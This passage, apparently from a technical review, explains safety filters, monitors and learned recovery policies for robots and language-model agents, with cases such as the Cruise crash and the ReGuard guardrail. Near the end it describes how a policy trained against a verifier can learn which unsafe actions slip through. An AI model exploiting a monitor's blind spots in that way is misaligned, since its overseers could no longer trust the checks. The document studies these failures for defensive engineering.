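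A theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose. With the settings for the simulated arm, the share of such steps in a run of T steps is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T,

with a probability of at least 95%. For 100 steps this comes to 47%. The theorem also doesn't say which steps these are, so they could include the one just before a collision. And it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may not be true once the recovery policy starts taking over. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

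Their experiments are stronger evidence. A simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The adaptive filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the experimenters delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled, and the adaptive filter had the highest success rate.

In 480 runs, a physical robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When a recording included a sudden jerk, both UNISafe and the adaptive filter prevented many of the misses. When the camera images were ten frames (about two-thirds of a second) old, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many misses as the next best method. Old images still look familiar, which may be why UNISafe did not react strongly enough to them.

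The adaptive filter can respond only after it observes an error. The car had some distance in which to do this between entering the slippery zone and reaching the obstacle. A cart that first detects a wet floor when it brakes for a wall has no such distance left.

### When safe and dangerous states look the same

World models can also make errors when they compress an image. If a model discards the position of an obstacle, a safe state and a dangerous one may have the same latent state. Any filter that receives only the latent state must then give the same output for both.

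Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calculate how many safe actions a filter has to refuse as a result. They sort recorded steps into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions, and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. To refuse every dangerous step in the recordings, the filter must refuse every cell that contains one, including all the safe steps in it. The smallest possible share of safe steps refused is therefore

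safe steps in cells that also contain a dangerous step ÷ all safe steps.

The overlap is the share of safe steps that fall in cells that also contain dangerous steps. If ten cells contain 100 safe steps each, and all the dangerous steps are in two of the cells, the overlap is 20%. If the compression scatters the dangerous steps over nine cells, the overlap is 90%.

They measured the overlap in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball to a goal and the recovery policy only brakes. A block in the maze appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. They compared three latent states: the planner's own, one from a world model that also learned to predict danger, and one from a separate network trained only to predict danger. They calibrated the filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

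| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted where the block is the cause | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model also trained on danger | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

The calibrated filters can make different decisions within a cell, so they refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap. But they could not recover information that the latent state had lost. The scenes in each of 600 pairs differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

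This filter still met its 2% target because most dangerous actions involved the walls, and it could predict those dangers from the ball's position. But it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. A guarantee about the average can therefore hold even when the filter lacks information about a particular hazard. The separate safety network did much better, and with it the planner reached as many goals as with no filter. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model, so they may be quite different elsewhere.

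The two uncertainty measures described above might not reveal in time that the model is missing an obstacle. A model that omits the block can predict the ball's motion accurately, and several such models can make similar predictions, until the ball hits the block.

### Can uncertainty estimates be trusted where data are missing?

Engineers can check an uncertainty estimate only by comparing it with real errors, which they can't do where data are missing. In those regions, how much a set of networks disagrees depends on their design and random starting weights as well as on the data. The Gaussian process in the previous section has a similar weakness, because an assumption about how smoothly the dynamics vary determines how fast its range widens away from the data.

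Engineers can test an uncertainty estimate by deliberately leaving out data. Seo and colleagues removed every failure from the car's training data, and the filter still recognised most of the unsafe states. A team building a delivery robot could train it only on dry floors and measure whether the uncertainty rises on a wet floor before the robot has to brake. The slippery-zone result suggests that it may not rise in time. Passing such a test is evidence that the estimate can handle the gap the team created and similar gaps, but some real gaps will be ones that nobody thought of.

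When the unknown quantity is physical, a measured range is usually better evidence than disagreement between networks. A team can measure how well the cart brakes on soapy tiles and add a margin, but it can't do the same for a latent state because the numbers in it have no fixed physical meaning.

Treating every unfamiliar state as dangerous is a reasonable precaution while the robot can still return to familiar ones. UNISafe assumes the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions while it works. If something pushes the robot into an unfamiliar state, its recovery policy has to act on predictions that the filter has already classified as unreliable. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm tests, UNISafe repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and called the recovery policy, which could not bring the arm back to a familiar state.

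## What if no recovery exists, or taking over does the harm?

A well-trained recovery policy with an accurate model still fails if it takes over too late. Suppose the cart is moving at 10 m/s and is 8 m from the wall. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop, so even if it brakes at once, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s, whether the task policy, the recovery policy or a person is in control.

### States that no policy can save

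Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the idea, defines it as a state from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, fixed or moving, whatever path it follows. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a wall, and notes that the region grows dramatically with speed. For the cart, the region extends 10 cm from the wall at 1 m/s and 10 m at 10 m/s.

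The viability kernel is the set of states from which escape is still possible. The concept comes from the branch of mathematics that Aubin set out in *Viability Theory* (1991). If F is the failure set, the kernel is

K = {x : at least one policy keeps the path from x out of F forever}.

The recoverable set R of any recovery policy lies inside K, but K can be much larger. Suppose the cart carries glassware, so its recovery policy brakes at only 4 m/s², although the brakes can reach 5 m/s². The table shows what happens at 10 m/s.

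| Distance to the wall | Recovery policy, 4 m/s² | Full braking, 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 13 m | Stops 0.5 m short | Stops 3 m short |
| 11 m | Hits the wall at 3.5 m/s | Stops 1 m short |
| 8 m | Hits the wall at 6 m/s | Hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |

At 11 m the cart is in K but not in R, so a better recovery policy would save it. At 8 m it is outside K, and only an earlier takeover or a lower speed could have prevented the crash. A test that just counts crashes doesn't separate these cases, so a team might retrain the recovery policy when the monitor is at fault.

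Even at 8 m, full braking reduces the energy of the impact by 44%. But training a recovery policy only to minimise the chance of failure doesn't reward the slower crash, since both crashes count as failures. Designers have to penalise the speed of impact separately.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute K for machines with few state variables. When obstacles move, K also depends on where they will go. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* presents an algorithm that approximates K for robots in this setting. The paper achieves safety without a time limit in two special cases, but concludes that this isn't possible in general.

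### Outside the guarantee, with no alarm

Every safety theorem in the earlier sections has a starting condition. The cart's proof requires a positive margin, and Black-Box Simplex's proof requires a stored plan that is already safe. If the cart starts 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, its theorem doesn't apply. A machine outside a certified region may still recover, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

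A machine can also leave the region during operation. A shove may be stronger than any disturbance in the model, or a box may fall off a shelf 8 m in front of a cart that had 30 m of clear floor. The box changes the failure set without changing the cart's position or speed. *Policy Library CBF*, a 2026 method for robots that discover obstacles as they go, allows for such changes and warns that a plan that is safe given the latest sensor data may not be safe after the next update.

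A cart that moves slowly enough to stop within the clear space it can see can still hit a box that falls into that space. To avoid this, the cart would have to slow down beside every shelf, and its designers would make it do so only if they had thought of falling boxes.

The monitor can detect the box once it has landed, but a hazard missing from the definition of failure causes no alarm. If the monitor measures only the distance to walls, it calculates a comfortable margin when the wall ahead is 30 m away, even if there is an open lift shaft at 8 m. The task policy stays in control until the cart falls in. A measure of model uncertainty might rise if the shaft looks unfamiliar, but a cart trained in a building with lift shafts may treat one as ordinary floor.

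### Trying several recovery policies

When a state is in K but outside R, a different recovery policy might work. *Policy Library CBF* therefore gives the filter a library of them, such as braking, changing lanes to the left and changing lanes to the right. In each control cycle, the filter works as follows:

1. It simulates every policy in the library for a few seconds, using the latest estimate of the machine and its surroundings.
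2. It keeps the policies whose simulated paths avoid failure, and works out which actions the machine could take now under the safety constraint for each path.
3. It selects the policy that leaves the largest set of allowed actions.
4. From that set, it applies the action closest to the task policy's proposal.

If no policy passes, the filter applies the one whose simulated path has the best safety margin, with no guarantee that this will avoid failure.

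The library can handle any state that at least one of its policies can handle. A theorem gives a condition for having enough policies. Suppose some escape path stays at least half a metre from every obstacle. If the library contains a policy whose path is always less than half a metre from that one, that policy will also avoid a collision. If the escape path passes closer to an obstacle, the policy's path must match it more closely, which usually requires a larger library.

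The method's designers compared it with filters that have a single recovery policy, and with a version that uses the same library but picks the policy that changes the task policy's action least. Each figure in the table covers 100 simulated runs. Failures include runs where the filter found no allowed action and, in the corridor, runs that timed out.

| Test | Best filter with one recovery policy | Library, least change | Library, most allowed actions |
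|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a hospital corridor | 86% failed | 99% failed | 14% failed |
| Car on black ice | 14% failed | 34% failed | 0% failed |
| Drone in a warehouse, simplified model | 68% failed | 82% failed | 0% failed |
| Drone among moving spheres, fuller model | 1% failed | 16% failed | 0% failed |

In the corridor test, stretchers that filled the whole width came towards the robot faster than it could retreat. Stopping left it in their way, and it could escape only by entering a side room. The filters with one recovery policy could only retrace the robot's route, so they were almost certain to fail this test. On the ice, the tyres had a quarter of their normal grip. Braking alone failed in at least 62% of runs, because the car often needed to steer around an obstacle.

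Even with more policies to choose from, the library did worse than the best single policy in all four tests when it used the "least change" rule. This rule tends to keep the robot on its original route until it has too little time or space to escape. A recovery system designed to interfere as little as possible may therefore act too late, even if it has a suitable manoeuvre available.

A zero in the table means no failures in 100 runs, which supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%, by the calculation in the section on testing. In the last test, a single recovery policy failed only once, so a library of them adds little when one policy already covers most situations.

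The simulations cover only a few seconds. A policy that held the cart's speed at 10 m/s would pass a three-second check starting 35 m from the wall, although the cart would end up 5 m from the wall, too close to stop. *Policy Library CBF* proves lasting safety only for libraries of policies that already have valid safety certificates, and only if the machine's dynamics and the constraints don't change.

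The method helps with hazards that appear late if designers have foreseen that kind of hazard. The car's filter received the correct grip value as soon as the car reached the ice, and the library already included lane changes. The hospital robot generated its room-entry policies while it was running, but someone had already realised that it might need to enter a room. Building a library with a broad range of manoeuvres during operation remains an open problem. If the filter's simulation leaves out the lift shaft, every path across it looks safe, however many policies the library contains.

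### The cost of needless takeovers

A monitor can also take control when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby call a missed danger a failure of omission and a needless intervention a failure of commission. For a system with a monitor, they bound the total risk per hour by

c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × P₂).

The first half covers missed dangers and the second covers needless alarms:

- c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a missed danger and a needless alarm.
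- M₁ and M₂ are the hourly rates of each that come from parts the monitor shares with the main system, such as sensors.
- F is how often the main system fails per hour.
- P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a failure.
- P₂ is the probability that it has a flaw that could make it raise a false alarm, and G is how many false alarms per hour it raises if it does.

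In the earlier example of a simple monitor, the rate of missed failures was at most one per million hours, leaving shared parts aside. But if P₂ is one in 1,000 and a flawed monitor raises a false alarm every hour, the expected rate of false alarms is one per 1,000 hours, a thousand times higher. The first half of the formula is small because danger is rare, but a false alarm can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if a false alarm has serious consequences, engineers need either very strong evidence that the monitor has no such flaws, with P₂ around one in a million, or tests showing that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise false alarms.

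In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled several times and rolled violently. A monitor was programmed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The plane really was rolling faster than that, so the monitor's false alarm triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

The monitor did what its designers had specified, so making it more reliable wouldn't have helped. Its rule for recognising a fault was wrong in the situation where a reset was most dangerous. False alarms of this kind are more likely in emergencies, because emergencies produce unusual readings.

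### When a better recovery policy causes more failures

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the recovery policy does after it takes over. Suppose a monitor triggers 10,000 takeovers, and only 100 of them happen when there is real danger. In those 100 cases, the task policy would have failed 90 times, and the recovery policy fails 10 times. In the other 9,900 cases, the task policy would never have failed, but the recovery policy fails 1% of the time, perhaps because it brakes hard in front of other traffic.

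| | Failures if the task policy keeps control | Failures if the recovery policy takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real dangers | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 false alarms | 0 | 99 |
| Total | 90 | 109 |

The recovery policy is nine times as reliable in real danger, yet the takeovers cause 19 more failures than they prevent. Improving it in real danger can't solve the problem, because even if it never failed there, the total would be 99 failures, compared with 90 without takeovers. A team that tested the recovery policy only on real dangers would see 10 failures instead of 90 and conclude that it should be deployed.

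Even a good monitor can produce such a high share of false alarms. If real danger arises once in 100,000 control cycles, a monitor that raises a false alarm in one safe cycle in 1,000 produces almost exactly this share.

Takeovers prevent 80 failures in the real dangers, and each false alarm causes 0.01 failures on average. At 8,000 false alarms, the harm equals the benefit, so the system does more good than harm only if more than about one takeover in 81 responds to real danger. Halving the false alarms would lower total failures from 109 to about 60. Making each false alarm ten times less likely to cause a failure would lower the total to about 20. Engineers can often prevent more failures by making needless takeovers safer than by improving how the recovery policy handles real danger.

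Counting failures also treats them all as equally bad. If a failure after a false alarm is usually a minor bump, and a failure in real danger usually injures someone, 109 failures may do less harm than 90. The costs c₁ and c₂ account for this difference in harm, but someone has to estimate them.

Raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms, but the alarm then misses more real dangers or detects them later. For the Airbus A340 whose low-fuel warning never reached the crew, Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. This would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. If there were a false alarm, the crew would only have to work through a checklist.

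### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

A takeover can also do harm when the danger is real. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet.

The danger began with a hazard that the car's software didn't check for, a collision between the pedestrian and another vehicle. According to the engineering firm Exponent's analysis, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with Californian regulators, the car was tracking both and checking whether either would cross its own path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, her predicted path and the other vehicle's were consistent with a collision. Cruise staff later called the scenario an "insane hypothetical".

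The car then went from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one in about half a second. When the pedestrian entered its lane, she was 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead and the car was moving at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s). Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 5 m/s², and Koopman reports that the car would have avoided her completely if it had started braking then. It sent its braking command 0.53 seconds later, when it was roughly 2 m away. Stopping from there would have required about 17 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. Cruise wrote in its public summary that the car "unavoidably struck her", but the collision had still been avoidable half a second before the car braked.

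The dragging was a separate failure. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software could respond to a collision by pulling over out of traffic or by staying where it was, depending on factors such as where the impact occurred and who was involved. It classified this impact as a side collision, so it pulled over. In effect, the software had the right recovery policy available but chose the wrong one because it had misclassified the collision. A map error also contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

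The car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. One of its cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them as part of a person. The car stopped when it detected a wheel slipping, which it treated as a fault in its ability to move. Koopman writes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The fallback that ended the dragging relied on a simple physical signal and didn't need to recognise her.

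Exponent found no hardware or software fault behind the crash. The pullover was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk isn't necessarily as low as possible. Pulling over is often a good idea after a minor bump, because a stopped car blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars out of the way quickly.

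Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's closing report, records that Cruise had by then ceased operations. Koopman recommends more broadly that, after a collision, a car should not move until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for a remote operator. This would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane unnecessarily, but an operator can move the car later and cannot undo an injury caused by moving it too soon.

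## Does a learned recovery policy only move the trust problem elsewhere?

After the Cruise crash, an engineer could train a better network to classify collisions and choose the fallback, but someone would then have to show that this network can be trusted.

### The objection and the regress

Suppose a company distrusts its delivery robot's task policy because it is a large neural network. Nobody can explain in detail how it works, its training covered a limited range of situations, and tests can't show that it fails rarely enough. If the company trains a second network to recover and a third to decide when to switch, all three doubts apply to those networks too.

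The doubts about trusting a learned task policy may be even stronger for a learned recovery policy, because it is used less. If a robot runs for 10,000 hours and needs rescuing once every 100 hours, there are 10,000 hours of evidence about the task policy but only 100 takeovers by the recovery policy. Even if every takeover succeeds, this supports only the claim that the recovery policy fails in fewer than about 3% of takeovers.

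A practitioner interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) objected that, with a runtime monitor, safety is "moved from the model to the monitor instead, and it shouldn't be". *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a similar shift, in which a monitor reduces how much engineers must trust learned components but moves part of the assurance work from design to operation. Marzari and colleagues raise a version of the same objection when they warn that each learned certificate is another network that needs verification.

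If the company adds another network to check the monitor, that network needs checking too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI systems, compares this to the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards.

Extra guards also help less and less if they share faults. Suppose the task policy fails in 1% of runs, and each learned guard prevents 90% of the failures that reach it. For the last column of the table, suppose also that 5% of the task policy's failures come from a fault that defeats every guard, such as a gap in their shared training data.

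| Learned guards | Failures per 100,000 runs, no shared faults | Failures per 100,000 runs, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One | 100 | 145 |
| Two | 10 | 60 |
| Three | 1 | 51 |

With the shared fault, no number of similar guards can bring the total below 50.

A proof, a physical limit or a guard's own test record can justify trusting the guard without another guard behind it, so the regress can stop there. Defenders of learned recovery policies give four reasons why it can.

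### Recovery is a narrower task

A recovery policy has a simpler goal than a task policy. In the touchdown game of *Turning Safety into Competence*, the task policy has to outmanoeuvre an opponent, while the recovery policy only has to keep the robot from falling, leaving the field or colliding. The recovery policy trains against a simulated opponent that tries to make it fail.

A narrower task can also be tested more thoroughly. Suppose the task policy faces 1,000 kinds of situation and the recovery policy only 50. With 10,000 tests spread evenly, a team can run 10 per kind for the task policy or 200 per kind for the recovery policy. If every test succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate within any one kind is about 26% for the task policy and 1.5% for the recovery policy.

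This advantage exists only if the recovery policy faces fewer kinds of situation, which a simpler goal doesn't guarantee. The touchdown robot's fallback policy reads the same 62 measurements as its task policy, controls the same 12 joints, and uses a network of similar size. It also has to start from whatever position the task policy leaves the robot in, and those positions may vary more when the robot is stumbling than when it is running.

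Designers can restrict the recovery policy as well as its goal. Goodall points out that the proof for recovery-based shielding relies on the backup controller and the uncertainty analysis, and is often easier if the backup comes from a restricted class, such as linear controllers. A team that replaces the linear controller with a neural network loses much of that benefit.

### Engineers can verify or check the learned part

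How a network learned doesn't matter if someone can check the result. Clement and colleagues' solver verifies a certificate without relying on how the network was trained, and Black-Box Simplex stays safe whatever plans its policies produce, provided its checker accepts only safe ones. In both cases, trust ultimately rests on a program that engineers wrote by conventional methods.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines a neural network with a hand-designed backup policy. The network steers the machine towards safety when it is far from the states the hand-designed policy can handle, and that policy takes over smoothly as the machine approaches them. The method keeps the machine safe even early in training, when the network may still be unreliable. Once trained, the network makes the invariant set significantly larger than in the earlier method that this one extends.

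Checking requires a property that a program can test. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, if a language model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. The guard would itself be such an algorithm, since running it on a text would show whether the text is forbidden. A program can decide whether a shopping cart costs more than $50, but no program can decide, for every piece of code an agent might write, whether running it would ever delete a file.

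A guard can avoid this limit if it may also block some permitted outputs. *Law at the Speed of AI* uses this freedom to restrict a learned overseer, which can refuse an act that the written rules allow but can't authorise one that they forbid. The overseer's mistakes therefore never make the system more permissive than the rules.

Refusing to act works as a fallback when waiting is safe, as it usually is for a legal or financial agent. But a car heading for an obstacle can't refuse to steer, so it needs a recovery policy that proposes a better action, and a mistake in that action can cause a crash.

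### Harm requires both policies to fail

An accident happens only if the task policy goes wrong and the rescue fails too. Let p be the chance that the task policy needs rescuing during a run, m the chance that the monitor then misses the danger or reacts too late, and r the chance that the recovery policy fails after a timely takeover. Leaving needless takeovers aside, the chance of an accident is

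p × (m + (1 − m) × r).

With p = 1%, m = 20% and r = 10%, this is 0.28%, less than a third of the task policy's own failure rate. Even a perfect recovery policy would lower it only to 0.2%, because the monitor accounts for most of the remaining risk.

The values of m and r have to come from runs in which the task policy goes wrong, because those runs may also be hard for the monitor and the recovery policy. That is more likely if the two share a safety critic. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns of joint failures caused by a shared camera stream, map or latent state, and *Physical AI* adds shared memory, power and scheduling.

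Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think engineers can at least justify modest confidence that two components fail independently, and can detect signs that they don't. They also warn that difficult cases may not become rarer as a team works through them. A recovery policy that handles every known failure of the task policy may therefore still face new ones as often as before.

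### A fallible recovery policy can still prevent failures

A recovery policy can be worth having even if it isn't reliable enough for a safety case. *Turning Safety into Competence* tests this directly. It trains robots by four standard methods without a safety filter, then adds the same learned filter to each when the robots play. In the symmetric version of the game, each robot tries to reach the other's line, and in the asymmetric version one attacks and the other defends. The table gives the share of simulated games in which the robot violated a safety rule.

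| How the task policy learned to be safe | Symmetric: without → with filter | Asymmetric: without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes ended at a violation | 15.8% → 12.4% | 30.3% → 30.9% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 24.1% → 10.8% | 31.1% → 23.4% |
| Limit on expected violations (CPO) | 34.7% → 15.7% | 53.1% → 28.6% |
| Penalty adjusted during training | 30.9% → 8.5% | 32.4% → 24.3% |

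The filter reduced violations in seven of the eight comparisons, although it had no proven guarantees. In the eighth, violations hardly changed and the robot's win rate dropped from 68.1% to 46.0%. The benefit thus depends on the task policy. The weak recovery controllers in *SafeExplorer* increased falls.

The lowest rate in the table is still about one violation in every twelve games. Results like these can justify adding a recovery policy to a robot that a company would deploy anyway. But unless the combined failure rate is acceptable, they can't justify deploying a robot that would be unacceptable without a recovery policy.

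The benefit can also disappear if people rely on it. The best result in the table is a reduction by a factor of 3.6. If a company therefore accepts a task policy that gets into trouble four times as often, and the filter rescues the same share of cases, the robot ends up less safe than before. The company has then moved the trust problem from a task policy it had to test carefully to a recovery policy it has tested less.

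### A guardrail in which everything is learned

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a recovery system for agents that run on language models. Most guardrails for such agents block outputs they classify as unsafe, but ReGuard replaces them with safer actions. Its monitor and fallback are both learned, and they are the same network, the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

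They fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning in simulators. From a text description z of the situation and a proposed action a, it learns the score

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ + γ × min{ℓ, the best Q available next},

where ℓ is the safety margin after the action, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the margin after the action is 3 and the best score available next is −1, then the action scores 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The monitor rejects actions with negative scores, and the fallback policy favours actions with high ones.

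A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so training treats each token as an action. The margin changes only after the model finishes its answer and the simulator carries it out. If the model could choose any token from its vocabulary of over 100,000, it would probably write gibberish, so training allows only tokens that are likely under the original model.

In the main test, the agent steered a simulated car around obstacles using only text descriptions. The table shows what happened when each policy controlled the car for the whole run. In some runs the car neither failed nor reached the goal.

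| Policy in control | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that reads the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on another language model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard did far better than the policy trained on another model's judgments, so training on actual outcomes in the simulator made a large difference. But these figures measure only average performance.

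As a monitor, ReGuard approved 99% of the actions after which its own fallback policy would have kept the car safe, but also 44% of those after which the fallback policy would have failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover. If the objection is right, we should expect this error when one network evaluates its own recoveries.

Yet learning the two parts together also had an advantage. Another fallback policy, trained on the correct actions, reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it had control throughout, more often than ReGuard. But it helped little when paired with a separate monitor that looked only one step ahead, because that monitor often intervened too late. ReGuard's monitor had learned to intervene while its fallback policy could still help. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of three language models as the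 task policy, and it needed no retraining when the task policy changed.

Blocking the agent's output seemed to cause even fewer failures, but only because the simulation ended when the guardrail triggered, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

In the second test, on a shopping site, the agent had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the small model that ReGuard started from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to say much about reliability.

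In the third test, ReGuard could only give advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice, so this tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out the right action.

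In all three tests, the simulators provided reliable ground truth, either the exact distance to each obstacle or the exact total of the cart. For the driving tests, Pandya and colleagues could also calculate a nearly ideal filter from the car's position and heading. They state that the method needs simulators with reliable safety signals, which many uses of agents still lack. A simulator can add up a shopping cart, but it is much harder to build one that measures the harm an agent could do by negotiating a bad contract. Without such a simulator, the team would have to train the guardrail on somebody's judgment of what is harmful, and would then have to trust that judgment.

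### What the verifiers themselves rest on

Robotics has the same difficulty. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers, meaning any person, rule or program that scores a robot's behaviour, such as the monitor in a recovery system. It compares them by availability (how easily, early and often they can give scores) and credibility (how much a good score reveals about the task). Across four families, it finds that credibility falls as availability rises.

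| Who or what judges | Availability | What the judgment rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Low, since each judgment takes human effort | The person's understanding of the task, which may be inconsistent |
| A written rule or proof | High once the robot's state is known | The rule, the state estimate and the model of the dynamics |
| A learned model | High, with scores throughout a task | Accuracy on data unlike its training data |
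| A signal from the robot's own model, such as its uncertainty | Highest, since the robot already computes it | An indirect link between the model's signals and what happens |

A monitor has to act within milliseconds, so a person is usually too slow. Monitors based on learned models or internal signals are fast enough, but researchers establish their credibility less often than that of other kinds.

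Studies usually evaluate a learned verifier by how often it agrees with human labels, but they rarely report how often those labels are wrong. Agreement also varies with the input. One verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded videos and world-model-generated videos of the same tasks.

A monitor needs more than high average agreement. Wan and colleagues argue that a verifier that decides whether actions may go ahead must have no exploitable region, meaning no set of bad actions that a search can find and the verifier scores as good. Training a task policy with the monitor in place is such a search, because the policy learns which actions get through. Training also changes the data the monitor receives, which can invalidate a conformal guarantee made beforehand.

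They propose a test for this problem. After training a policy against one verifier, the team also scores it with a panel of verifiers that played no part in training. The useful figure is

improvement according to the panel ÷ improvement according to the training verifier.

If success rises from 50% to 80% as measured by the training verifier but only from 50% to 56% as judged by the panel, the ratio of the panel's gain to the verifier's is 6/30, or 0.2. Most of the apparent improvement then comes from satisfying the verifier. Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark for how easily policies can exploit robot verifiers, and every agreement rate in their survey came from behaviour that nobody had optimised to fool the verifier.

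*Turning Safety into Competence* offers some reassurance here. Its own task policy was trained with the learned filter in place, so it could have learned to exploit the filter's weaknesses. It violated a safety rule in 10.0% of symmetric games, compared with 8.5% to 15.7% for the four policies that were paired with the filter only after training. In asymmetric games it had fewer violations than any of those four. But a violation also lost the game, so training gave the policy little incentive to find unsafe actions that the filter would miss. The danger is greater when an unsafe shortcut helps with the task.

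### Guarding AI or assuring it

Engineers disagree about which parts of a system should provide the evidence for trusting it. Bloomfield and Rushby want to trust learned components as little as possible. In what they call the dependability perspective, simpler systems guard the AI, and still simpler ones may guard those, until the last guard is conventional software or hardware that engineers understand well enough to assure. The trustworthiness perspective instead tries to assure the learned components themselves through training, testing and analysis.

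The best argument for guarding is that engineers who understand a system can conclude more from the same tests. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical method for a system that engineers are already 95% confident is free of faults. After n hours without a failure, they can expect about 10n more failure-free hours, so 10,000 hours of testing can support a claim about 100,000 hours of use. A team that doesn't know how its network works has no comparable starting confidence, so the same tests support a much weaker claim.

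The evidence for the guard also remains valid when the AI changes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property "separation". The safety case covers the gate that checks actions, so engineers can replace the component that proposes them. The paper warns that a widely used certification method breaks this separation. Hu's statistical certificate doesn't provide separation either, because the certificate applies only to the task policy used in the tests.

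Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven architectures for systems such as self-driving cars. They rate only the three with a conventional backup guard as assured. They rate one that combines different perception systems into a single model of the surroundings as weakly assured, and the other three as unassured. A conventional guard is enough for a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area, because ordinary navigation equipment can check its position. They suggest changing some products to make such guards possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

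On ordinary roads, a guard can't check an action without knowing what is around the car. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, and never worked out her path. A guard that relied on that software couldn't have checked the car's actions against her path, even if the guard's own code had been flawless.

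Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", and consider the alignment of opaque models intractable. But they concede that guards may need AI too, and ask for AI-based checkers that differ from the systems they check and are demonstrably more reliable. A learned recovery policy must meet the same standard, and the objection is that nobody yet knows how to show that most such policies do.

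One reason to assure learned components is that conventional guards miss some hazards. One study sorted road accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes had some effect against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at intersections. A learned guard could recognise more hazards, react earlier and brake less abruptly. If a system will need learned perception anyway, making that perception more reliable benefits both the guard and the task policy.

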